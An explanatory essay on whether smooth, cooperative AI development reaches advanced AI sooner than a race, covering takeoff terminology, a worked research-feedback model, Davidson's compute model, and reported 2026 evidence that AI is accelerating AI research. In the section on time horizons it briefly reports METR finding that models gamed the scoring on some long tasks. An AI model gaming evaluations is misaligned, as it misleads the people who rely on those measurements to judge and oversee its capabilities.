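# Does gradual, cooperative AI development arrive sooner than a race?

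## What do "slow", "smooth" and "faster" mean here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. A timeline is the number of years until AI reaches a stated level of capability, and forecasters' timelines for AGI differ widely. In a race, rivals each try to be first and give up safety, sharing or quality for speed. In cooperative development, they share results, standards or limits on speed. Much debate on AI policy assumes that a race shortens timelines and cooperation lengthens them, but some people argue that steady, coordinated progress would bring advanced AI sooner than an all-out race.

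Their case rests on three arguments. First, useful early AI systems speed up later AI research, so a path with many such systems reaches AGI sooner. Second, rivals waste effort by repeating each other's work in secret and on spending that cancels out. In the classic arms race that Katja Grace describes in Time, for example, both sides buy weapons and neither gains on the other, though she thinks AI differs from this model in crucial ways. Third, rushed work causes accidents, scandals or funding collapses that halt a whole field for a time. The main argument on the other side is that a race draws in money and talent that a calmer field would never attract.

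These three arguments depend on different things, so someone could accept any one of them and reject the others. The argument about research feedback depends on whether weak systems are useful before strong ones exist, which could also be true in a race. The argument about wasted effort depends on how rivals treat each other, and the one about setbacks depends on how much they hurry.

### Pace, shape and organisation

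Pace is how many years it takes to reach a goal. Shape is whether progress towards that goal is smooth or sudden. Smooth, or gradual, progress comes in many small steps, with useful weaker systems before powerful ones. Progress is sudden if weak systems have little effect until someone crosses a threshold and capability jumps. Organisation is whether the developers race or cooperate.

Pace and shape can combine in any way. *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines*, a forum post on this confusion, explains two of the less obvious pairings. Someone who thinks every improvement in AI is hard to get will expect progress to be smooth and AGI to be far off. Someone who thinks explosive growth needs only a low level of capability will expect a sudden jump soon, before anyone has had time to build weaker systems into the economy. Progress could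 also be smooth and AGI soon, and *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for preferring this combination. AGI could be sudden and late if it needs a single idea that nobody has until 2090 and every earlier system has little practical use.

Both races and cooperation can be smooth or sudden. Two companies that each release a slightly better model every few months to beat the other are racing smoothly. If one of them works in secret and stumbles on a breakthrough, the race becomes sudden. A group of laboratories that publishes every modest result is cooperating smoothly. Its cooperation would be sudden if it agreed to train nothing large for ten years and then switched on a system far beyond its predecessors. In any of these four cases, AGI could arrive in 2040 or in 2130, depending on how hard it is to build.

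Some combinations of starting date and speed may be more likely than others. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra compares several views of what happens once AI automates all scientific thinking. She gives them all the same starting date of 2028 for clarity, but adds in a footnote that a slower transformation afterward probably goes with a later starting date. This seems right if the same difficulty delays both the start and the transformation.

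### How "slow" came to mean smooth

AI forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period between the first AI that transforms work or research and AI far beyond human ability. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. He used "slow" in its ordinary sense, for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, while a fast one would take minutes, hours or days.

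Four years later, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the words a different sense in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He contrasted a breakthrough within a small group ("fast takeoff") with a continuous acceleration spread much more widely ("slow takeoff"). That contrast mixes the shape of growth with who does the work, but the test he proposed concerns only shape. Takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Similarly, in a slow takeoff an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

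World output growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. To double in four years it must grow at about 19% a year, and to double in one year it must grow by 100%. Takeoff would be slow, for example, if growth stayed at 3% for a long while, rose to 19% for four years, and only then reached 100%. It would be fast if growth stayed at 3% until the year in which output doubled. The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise, any economy that ever doubled in a year would count as having a slow takeoff, because that year always falls within a longer period in which output also doubles.

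The test doesn't set a date for the explosive year, so a takeoff that Christiano calls slow could begin next year, and one that he calls fast could begin in a century. The one small exception is a doubling of output over the next twelve months, straight after decades of ordinary growth. That takeoff would have to count as fast, because there would have been no time for the four-year doubling.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the test in a published chat log. Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of sudden takeoff, was willing to predict that no four-year doubling would come first, provided that an AI consuming the solar system within days counts as a doubling of output. He objected that the phrasing obscures his actual view, that growth will be roughly normal until everyone dies. He also expects regulation to prevent even very capable systems from showing up in economic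 statistics. *For every choice of AGI difficulty* suggests replacing world output with some measure of AI capabilities and keeping the same intervals. This version doesn't depend on regulators and customers, but it requires a definition of a doubling in capabilities.

### The dispute over the word

Christiano also argued that smoother progress gives AI a larger impact sooner. If he is right, "slow takeoff" may be the faster route, and Raymond Arnold argued for dropping the term for this reason in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024). Arnold, who writes on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this debate, admits that he long thought slow takeoff meant one that took more calendar time. Christiano happened to expect progress to be both smoother and later, so readers had little reason to distinguish the two. Arnold thinks the term has led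 to a lot of wasted argument among specialists, and he expects it to mislead policymakers as they start to pay attention.

He proposed "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements. He would also accept "soft" and "hard", which have a longer history in the field. He thought people wouldn't stick with "continuous" and "discontinuous" because they have too many syllables. *For every choice of AGI difficulty* recommends "gradual" and "sudden".

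In the comments under Arnold's post, one reader defended the old word, arguing that speed means slope. For example, someone who flies from Los Angeles to New York on Friday travels faster than someone who set out by car on Monday, even if the driver gets there first. Another reader replied that people usually ask how soon AI will come, and that a friend who asks how soon you can be in New York does not want to hear that the "slowest" flight lands at two and the "fastest" at five. The first reader partly conceded. The slope reading is good English, but it doesn't work when someone has asked about dates.

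Another reader cared most about duration, meaning the time between the first transformative AI and AI far beyond human ability, and pointed out that a smooth takeoff can still be short. Suppose developers get steadily better systems just by using more computing power in training, and that the first transformative system takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations to train and the first vastly superhuman one takes 10³⁴. The second system needs only about three times as many operations, so it might arrive a year after the first, even with smooth progress throughout.

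Another complaint was that "smooth" sounds reassuring, as though ordinary people would have time to notice and respond. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares a smooth takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, with no point much higher than the point a millimetre away, but still too dangerous to ski down. The essay discusses Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a model in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Cotra and Kelsey Piper describe an even faster scenario in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*. They argue that a laboratory whose AI can fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000 times and might have vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

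Perhaps the most useful suggestion was to replace paired labels such as "slow" and "fast" with a start point, an end point and a number of years. "Slow takeoff" can mean more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. One commenter wrote his forecast from mid-2024 as 1.5/1/0.5, meaning 1.5 years to transformative AI, another year to fully human-level AI and another half a year to superhuman AI. He gave a friend's forecast as 4/2/0.1. The friend expects a later start and a much more abrupt finish, and no single adjective would convey both. The labels are still in use, though. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, uses "slow takeoff" for gradual improvement over months or years, and notes that people often use "soft takeoff" interchangeably with it.

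### Faster than what, and to where?

Whether slow takeoff is "faster" depends on the point of comparison. Yudkowsky called it disingenuous to say that slow takeoff brings AI's impact sooner, because people who expect slow takeoff usually expect the large impact later, counting from today. It comes earlier only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and that date depends on how AI improves. *For every choice of AGI difficulty* holds the difficulty of the problem constant, as its title indicates. That condition was added to the title after a reader objected that one person can consistently expect a sudden takeoff next week while another expects a gradual one between 2150 and 2200.

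A fair comparison of racing and cooperation is between two ways of organising work on the same technical problem. If a field that raced succeeded before a different field that cooperated, the first field's problem may have been easier.

"Faster" also depends on the endpoint, which could be the first time any developer reaches a capability or the later point when that capability is widely used. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* similarly distinguishes "capabilities takeoff speed", how quickly AI improves, from "impact takeoff speed", how quickly its effect on the world grows. The delay between the two endpoints can be long. Yudkowsky gives the example of vaccines, which can take a day to design, with nearly all the remaining time going to bureaucracy. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI within a few years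 but expect it to transform the physical world only very slowly.

The third finish line is use that lasts without a reversal. The choice of finish line can change which approach is faster, as in this invented example of an AI system that diagnoses patients. If developers race, the system works in year 8 and most hospitals use it by year 14, but a series of deaths leads governments to ban it in year 15, and it returns for good in year 22. If developers cooperate, it works in year 10 and most hospitals use it from year 13 onwards, with no ban. Racing produces a working system two years sooner, but reaches wide use one year later and lasting use nine years later.

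The arguments for cooperation are stronger for some milestones than for others. Research feedback and wasted effort could change when the first working system is built. Setbacks can too, if they happen early enough, but an accident caused by a system already used in hospitals comes too late to affect that date. Someone who cares only about who reaches AGI first can therefore accept much of the argument about setbacks and still expect a race to get there sooner.

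## Why might smoother progress reach advanced AI sooner?

A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the full version, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse AGI first. Christiano bases his case for smooth progress on this point and on the claim that the weaker system would already transform the world. Investors also have a reason to fund the weaker system early. If a developer can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that merely transforms the world, and made enormous profits for six months. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano was partly revisiting older arguments by Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky on the same subject.

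With smoother progress, weaker AI systems are in use before advanced AI arrives, and *For every choice of AGI difficulty* lists three ways they help bring it about sooner. They do part of the work of AI research. They earn money, which draws funding, talent and computing power into the field. They also take over jobs elsewhere, which frees people to work on AI as researchers, engineers or producers of training data. All three effects grow as AI improves. If progress is sudden, people have to do nearly all the research themselves, which takes longer.

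Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical coding assistant that does 1% of the work of creating a new AI, then more advanced systems that do 2%, 5% or 50%, and finally AGI, which can do all of it. If people do the rest at their usual rate, the 1% assistant makes research about 1% faster and the 50% system makes it twice as fast. Christiano thinks such gains could compound quickly. In the chat log, he and Yudkowsky discussed an AI that doubles the speed of the whole field, and Christiano suggested that the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after the first would fit within a year.

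### A worked example

Suppose reaching AGI takes a fixed amount of research, D, and people do h units of it a year. If progress is sudden, AI gives no help until the work is finished, so AGI takes D/h years. If progress is smooth, AI help grows in proportion to the work completed, from nothing at the start to b times the human effort at the end. Once a share x of the work is finished, people and AI together do h(1 + bx) units a year. Adding up the time for every small step gives a total of (D/(hb)) × ln(1 + b) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

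Suppose D is 100, h is 5 and b is 2. The sudden path then takes 20 years and the smooth path about 11. Without AI, each quarter of the work would take five years. With AI, the first quarter takes 4.1 years, and the later ones take 2.9, 2.2 and 1.8. By the end, the field does 15 units of work a year, and AI does two-thirds of them.

*For every choice of AGI difficulty* illustrates the same result with a graph of research per year against time. The area under the line is the total research done, and both paths need the same area. The sudden path is a flat line at 5, which takes 20 years to cover an area of 100. The smooth path also starts at 5 but climbs to 15, so it covers that area sooner.

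This example includes only the first of the three effects, because human effort stays constant. If profits and freed-up workers also caused human effort to double gradually over the project, AGI would take about 8 years. The example is also gentler than Christiano's picture, because total research effort doubles about every seven years, while in his picture each doubling takes less time than the last.

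Davidson's takeoff model takes a similar approach in much more detail. His full report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy starts from the computing power that would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020, which plays the same role as D. Developers approach it by raising effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives his best guess that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as an AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* sets out separate feedback loops in which investment grows and hardware improves faster as AI automates more tasks.

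Davidson finds that including the work of pre-AGI systems shortens timelines. This is expected, since extra labour on a fixed task can only help in a model like this. The size of the effect depends on how much useful work the weaker systems do.

### When smooth progress is also harder

Progress might be smooth because every step is hard, which would also make D larger. If D is 200 instead of 100, the smooth path takes 22 years, two years longer than a sudden path with the original D. With b at 2, the smooth path takes longer than the sudden one if it requires more than about 1.82 times as much work. In general, the break-even ratio is b/ln(1 + b), which rises as AI becomes more helpful.

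| Peak AI help, as a multiple of human effort (b) | Years to AGI on the smooth path (D = 100, h = 5) | Extra difficulty that cancels the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.2 | 1.23 times |
| 1 | 13.9 | 1.44 times |
| 2 | 11.0 | 1.82 times |
| 5 | 7.2 | 2.79 times |
| 10 | 4.8 | 4.17 times |

Yudkowsky's objection is roughly that the arrival date of superintelligence depends on how AI improves. In the graph he considers correct, the slow-takeoff line starts to rise a little before the fast-takeoff line peaks and reaches its own peak later.

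The smooth path with D at 200 looks a lot like Christiano's graph. AI matches the human research effort in year 14, six years before AGI arrives on the sudden path, but the smooth path doesn't reach AGI until year 22. Smoother progress can therefore give AI a larger impact sooner, as Christiano originally claimed, even when it delays AGI.

*For every choice of AGI difficulty* avoids Yudkowsky's objection by holding difficulty constant, but this makes its claim less informative for forecasters. A forecaster who learns only that progress will be smooth should expect more help from weaker systems, which brings AGI closer, but should also take seriously the possibility that each improvement is hard, which pushes AGI further away. Which consideration matters more depends on why progress is smooth. Forecasters have reason to raise their estimate of AGI's difficulty if researchers keep finding that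 each improvement takes more work than the last, but not if weaker systems simply turn out to be useful.

One commenter on the post thought its claim amounted to the obvious point that, for any given difficulty, faster growth before takeoff means shorter timelines. Another agreed that this version was almost trivial, and thought the original wording owed some of its appeal to a stronger claim that may be false. This seems fair, but the trivial version is still useful because a forecaster who divides the estimated remaining work by today's rate of research leaves out the help from weaker systems. In the example, that omission could nearly double the estimated time.

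### What should the comparison hold fixed?

Several readers thought a sudden takeoff could still arrive sooner in some cases, even with difficulty held constant. One argued that if a sudden takeoff produced AGI tomorrow, it would have to be sooner, because a gradual takeoff couldn't finish by then. Another replied that these two scenarios differ in difficulty. If AGI could arrive tomorrow, we already know enough to build it, whereas if takeoff is going to be gradual, that is partly because we don't.

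The formula supports the reply because halving D halves the wait on both paths. But when very little work remains, there may be no time for the four-year doubling in Christiano's test, and so no gradual takeoff to compare with. Another commenter suggested treating the comparison as indeterminate in this case.

That commenter also gave another counterexample, which uses a different milestone. In it, a system half as difficult as AGI arrives in year 20 on either path. On the sudden path, AGI arrives that same year. On the smooth path, AGI would arrive in year 30 without feedback, and the commenter assumed that feedback brings this forward to year 25. AGI therefore arrives five years later on the smooth path than on the sudden one.

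The commenter's numbers are slightly inconsistent, because feedback also brings the halfway system forward from year 20 to year 10. If the remaining stretch still takes ten years, AGI arrives in year 20 on both paths. The commenter's point does hold when feedback is weaker. The smooth path in this example involves 1.5 times as much work as the sudden one. By the formula, it takes 20.8 years if b is 1, which is later than the sudden path, and 16.5 years if b is 2, which is sooner. Fixing an earlier milestone is another way of making the smooth path harder, and the break-even ratios in the table still apply.

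The reader who got the title changed asked what "all else being equal" means. It could mean equal total research effort, equal human research effort, or equal rules for deciding where resources go. The worked example holds human effort equal. If total effort, including AI's contribution, has to be equal, feedback makes no difference and both paths take 20 years. If only the rules are equal, investors respond to the profits from weaker systems, as in the 8-year version. This last interpretation seems the most realistic for forecasting, since people tend to invest more in things that are making money.

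### Would weaker systems help enough?

Yudkowsky doubts that a system slightly worse than AGI would have anything like AGI's effect. He points out that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain machinery but much less than 10% of our impact on the environment. Christiano answers that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will try to make every system useful. Yudkowsky thinks the comparison is still informative about what is possible, because a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain evidently opened up a huge range of new abilities.

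He also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, a chain that starts with one neutron dies out after about 1,000 in total, but raising that average to 1.001 makes the expected number grow without limit. If AI research works like this, weaker systems contribute little until they cross the threshold, and the sudden path is the better description even if the underlying technology improved in small steps.

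One reader of the LessWrong copy, *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"*, argued that progress can be smooth even if it depends on secrets, as long as no single secret unlocks everything. Different developers could each discover something worth about a billion dollars, and their discoveries could add up to steadily accelerating growth. Another reader suggested that real work needs many skills at once, so if AI suddenly becomes excellent at one, the others become the bottleneck and its overall usefulness still rises smoothly.

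But the bottlenecks that make progress smoother also limit how much AI can speed it up. Yudkowsky asked whether AI would have to speed up even the journal editors who approve papers. Christiano replied that he meant the output of the whole field, including realistic bottlenecks, and that he would have been wrong if a human gatekeeper became the main bottleneck. So the smooth path is much faster only if weak systems help with enough parts of research that the remaining parts don't hold everything up.

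A limit on useful resources matters for the same reason. One commenter on *For every choice of AGI difficulty* noted that the smooth path has no lead if the sudden path already has as much investment as the field can use. That would certainly remove the benefit of extra money and people, and it would also remove the benefit of AI labour if AIs doing research had to wait for the same scarce chips or experiments.

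A limit on usable effort delays progress less when it takes effect later. In the original example with D at 100 and b at 2, suppose the field can never use more than 10 units of effort a year. The smooth path reaches that ceiling after 6.9 years, halfway through the work, and needs 5 more years to finish, for a total of 11.9 years instead of 11.

The expected revenue and investment might also fail to appear. Yudkowsky expects regulation to block most of the profitable uses of AI, which would also block much of the investment they would attract. Christiano thought it improbable that the whole world would block these uses, and listed factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors among the areas with room to grow. A commenter on *For every choice of AGI difficulty* suggested that a laboratory improving its models very quickly may not bother to turn the current ones into products, because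 better ones will be ready soon. Revenue would then lag most where research was fastest, though the laboratory could still use its unsold models to speed up its own research.

### From smooth technology to cooperative policy

The argument so far compares possible worlds that differ in how AI technology behaves. It doesn't imply that developers who choose to go slower will get to AGI sooner. Slowing down means less research per year, and in the formula a lower h always delays AGI. Suppose developers on the smooth path agree to shared limits that cut human effort from 5 units a year to 4. AGI then takes 13.7 years instead of 11. That is still sooner than the 20 years of the sudden path, but these developers were never on that path.

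Cooperation could make up the difference in other ways. For example, laboratories that share their best research tools might get more help from AI. To get back to 11 years with human effort at 4, they would need to raise b from 2 to about 3.3. That is a large increase, but it might be possible if each laboratory would otherwise use much worse tools.

Some forms of caution would make progress slower and less smooth. Christiano thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse, for reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities, to use it to speed up AI research, and then one day become willing. Suppose the developers in the example ban AI help for the first half of the work and then allow it. The first half takes 10 years and the second takes 4.1, so AGI arrives about three years later than without the ban. Research speed also doubles overnight when the ban ends. The example leaves out any stock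 of unused chips and ideas, which could make the jump larger.

Competition may be one of the main reasons to expect smooth progress. Christiano thinks jumps like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, happen when a large laboratory enters an area where individual programmers had led progress. He doesn't expect this near AGI, because any newcomer would be competing with an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars and found the easy improvements. His story about someone raising half the money six months earlier to build a weaker system also assumes that rival investors are looking for such opportunities. If one organisation controlled all the research and felt no commercial pressure, it could more easily leave a profitable weaker system unbuilt.

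A race that suddenly brought in a huge amount of money could undermine the smoothness that a longer period of rivalry had produced. Christiano said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the industry went from spending $100 billion on research over its entire history to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

If rivals release each slightly better model as soon as they can, customers and other researchers can start using it right away. Christiano expects the usefulness of AI coding tools to rise smoothly, with the size of each step depending on fairly arbitrary decisions about when to release something. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy pointed out that developers increase the size of their models in jumps, so an ability that improves gradually with size can still appear abruptly from one generation to the next. The commenter's example was arithmetic in GPT-3, a language model from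 OpenAI.

Secrecy could make progress less smooth even in a very competitive field. Yudkowsky thinks somebody might spend $1 billion on the path that leads to AGI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it, while most of the industry's money goes elsewhere. He also expects that developers may hide a system if revealing it would attract unwelcome attention before the system was powerful enough to achieve what they wanted. A secretive laboratory would still benefit from using its own models in research, but other laboratories would not, and outside investors would have less reason to fund the field.

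Cooperation therefore does not always make progress smoother, and progress can be smooth without it. An agreement to publish results and share tools would help weaker AI systems speed up research, while an agreement to keep them secret would make that harder. Progress could also be smoother under open commercial rivalry than in a secret race or a secretive joint project.

People can use the benefits of smooth progress to argue for moving faster now. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents what its authors consider the strongest version of a view they associate with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On this view, a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, and time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it would be worth giving up some time before takeoff to have more during it. Even if smooth progress is both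 safer and faster, someone who wants developers to pace themselves today would still need a separate argument that pacing makes progress smoother.

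## Has AI progress been smooth, and does AI speed up AI research?

The argument about research feedback requires that AI improve in steps small enough for useful weaker systems to come first, and that those systems noticeably speed up AI research. There is fairly good evidence that progress has been smooth, but there was little evidence of a speed-up until autumn 2026, when outside researchers examined one developer's internal data.

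### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, spent several years looking for sudden jumps in past technologies. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a metric had been improving by 2% a year and then rose sevenfold at once, the jump would equal about 100 years of progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported that the group found ten large jumps in 37 trends, each clearly equal to more than 100 years of progress, and five moderate ones, each equal to between ten and 100 years.

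AI Impacts found ten large jumps in 37 trends, but it had searched specifically for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) describes collecting around ninety suggestions, many from questions posted on Facebook and Quora, and Discover reported that the project offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. The researchers then chose a metric for each candidate, preferring metrics for which they could find data. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, *Discontinuous progress investigation* mentions the cotton ginned per person per day as one option. AI Impacts (2015) therefore treats the result as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump, and warns that the collection probably contains many minor errors.

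Measuring jumps in years also makes them look bigger in slow-moving fields. Early nuclear weapons were worth about 6,000 years of earlier progress, partly because explosives had been improving so slowly. AI improves much faster, so a jump worth that many years would have to be enormous.

### The record in AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI put the recent pace at about 14 points a year. At that rate, a jump equal to ten years of progress would be 140 points at once, over three times the gain since GPT-4. No jump has come close to that, so AI progress has been smooth by AI Impacts' standard. But that standard is very lenient for AI. A laboratory that suddenly gained two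 years on its rivals would have a huge lead, yet AI Impacts wouldn't count the gain as even a moderate jump.

Epoch AI estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration in four measures of capability by fitting several curves to past data and checking how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Faster growth differs from a sudden jump because the lead over the old trend builds up gradually. At 1.9 times the old pace, the field would have been about 2.2 years ahead of the old trend by September 2026.

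METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a different measure, based on how long a skilled person would need to do a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates are closer to four months. Over a year, the horizon grows 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months, 8-fold if it doubles every four months, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

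The horizons are also getting harder to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises a METR report from May 2026 that estimated the longest horizon among public models at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 61 hours. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only about an hour and a half. When METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate because the model had gamed the scoring. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and thought companies' unreleased models had probably already reached that length.

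Neither measure rules out a sudden change in what AI can do for the economy. An average over many benchmarks can rise steadily while particular abilities appear abruptly. World output also hasn't begun to accelerate, so takeoff in Christiano's sense hasn't started. If output doubled in a single year before 2030, that would be a fast takeoff by his test, even if benchmark scores had risen smoothly.

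### Davidson's model of the feedback

Davidson's 2023 report was the first full attempt to estimate how much AI would speed up its own development. He built on Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast that assumed algorithms and hardware improve at steady exponential rates. Davidson used standard economic growth models to make both rates depend on research spending, and he modeled AI as doing part of the research before AGI exists.

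He assumed that AGI would require 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. He expected effective compute in the largest training runs to grow more than fivefold a year, and possibly a hundredfold, as developers crossed that gap. Crossing it would take 5.7 years at fivefold growth and two years at hundredfold growth. His median of about three years corresponds to roughly 22-fold growth a year.

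Three feedback loops produce this growth. In the first, more capable AI attracts more investment. Davidson estimated that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, while the world was spending only about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research. Investors would therefore have reason to spend more and plenty of room to do so. In the second loop, money and AI labour produce better chips, which allow larger training runs. In the third, AI helps find better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips.

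Davidson's conservative guess was that by the time AI could do 20% of tasks in the wider economy, it would be doing 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, making research about 1.3 times as fast. His more aggressive guess was that it would be doing 40% of those research tasks, making research about 1.8 times as fast. In his simulations, automating AI research cut the time AI took to go from 20% to 100% of tasks in the wider economy by a factor of about 2.5, so his median of three years would have been about seven and a half without it.

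The effect on timelines is smaller, because AI helps research much less before it can do 20% of tasks. Suppose that point is ten years away and AI gives no research help until then. Automation would then bring AGI in 13 years instead of 17.5, about a quarter sooner.

Davidson called the size of the speed-up a massive uncertainty, and the 10,000-fold gap is also a guess. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, which he thought might correspond to a gap of only about tenfold in computing power. But AI is much better at some tasks than others, so it could automate the easy fifth of cognitive work long before the rest. The investment loop could also be slow, because new researchers take years to train and chip factories are hard to expand quickly.

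In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing at an annualised rate of 8 times. This fits the first of Davidson's loops, but revenue speeds up research only if companies can find enough good chips and people to spend it on.

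### How much faster is AI research now?

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that one of the company's policy heads said Claude led about 0% of the process of building a new model at the start of 2026, 3% by March and 26% by August. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models to make the ratings, and they don't measure research speed. If Claude took over 26% of a fixed amount of work and people did the rest at their usual rate, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude mostly led projects that people would otherwise have skipped, the gain would be smaller.

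Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This is even weaker evidence about the pace of research, because a lot of code does nothing to improve a model.

Anthropic also has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it didn't believe its models had reached this point, but its estimates of the speed-up then rose quickly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5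 and about 1.7 times from that for Haiku 5.5.

A filing to investors in early November warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. By 10 November an updated filing treated it as already met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. The new wording doesn't necessarily reflect a change inside the company, since the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration.

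METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) between the two filings. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and staffing, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

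The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other laboratories' models. The confidence interval therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty, which comes from the choice of method.

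Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the baseline, growth between 2023 and 2025, may have been unusually low, and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement. The evidence for acceleration also depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test. Thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, though he thinks the unreleased models make that reading untenable.

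METR then examined whether AI was responsible for the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check this estimate.

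METR also did not have full access. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that METR couldn't assess how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety research.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. Those using its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regarded these informal polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a similar Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and cited research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Even accurate answers would measure individual productivity, and a company can't ship a model 12 times as fast just because each person finishes their tasks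 faster.

I am more confident that there is a speed-up than I am about its size. The benchmark trend, the interviews and METR's reading of the private evidence all indicate one. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free access to their models. The result also surprised informed people. Thezvi reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

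The finding is also some evidence against Yudkowsky's view that a system slightly short of AGI would have little effect. METR heard that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people and that fully autonomous contributions still play a minor role, so weaker systems have become useful before AGI, at least in AI research.

### Will the speed-up last?

Doubling the rate of AI progress probably requires researchers to get much more than twice as much work done. One reason, according to Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, is that capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms. If algorithms normally provide half of the growth in effective compute and training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total growth to double. If they normally provide two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.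 Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Second, finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, so that output is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and compute, then with compute fixed, doubling output takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra therefore estimates that AI must have multiplied research labour by four to nine to double overall progress.

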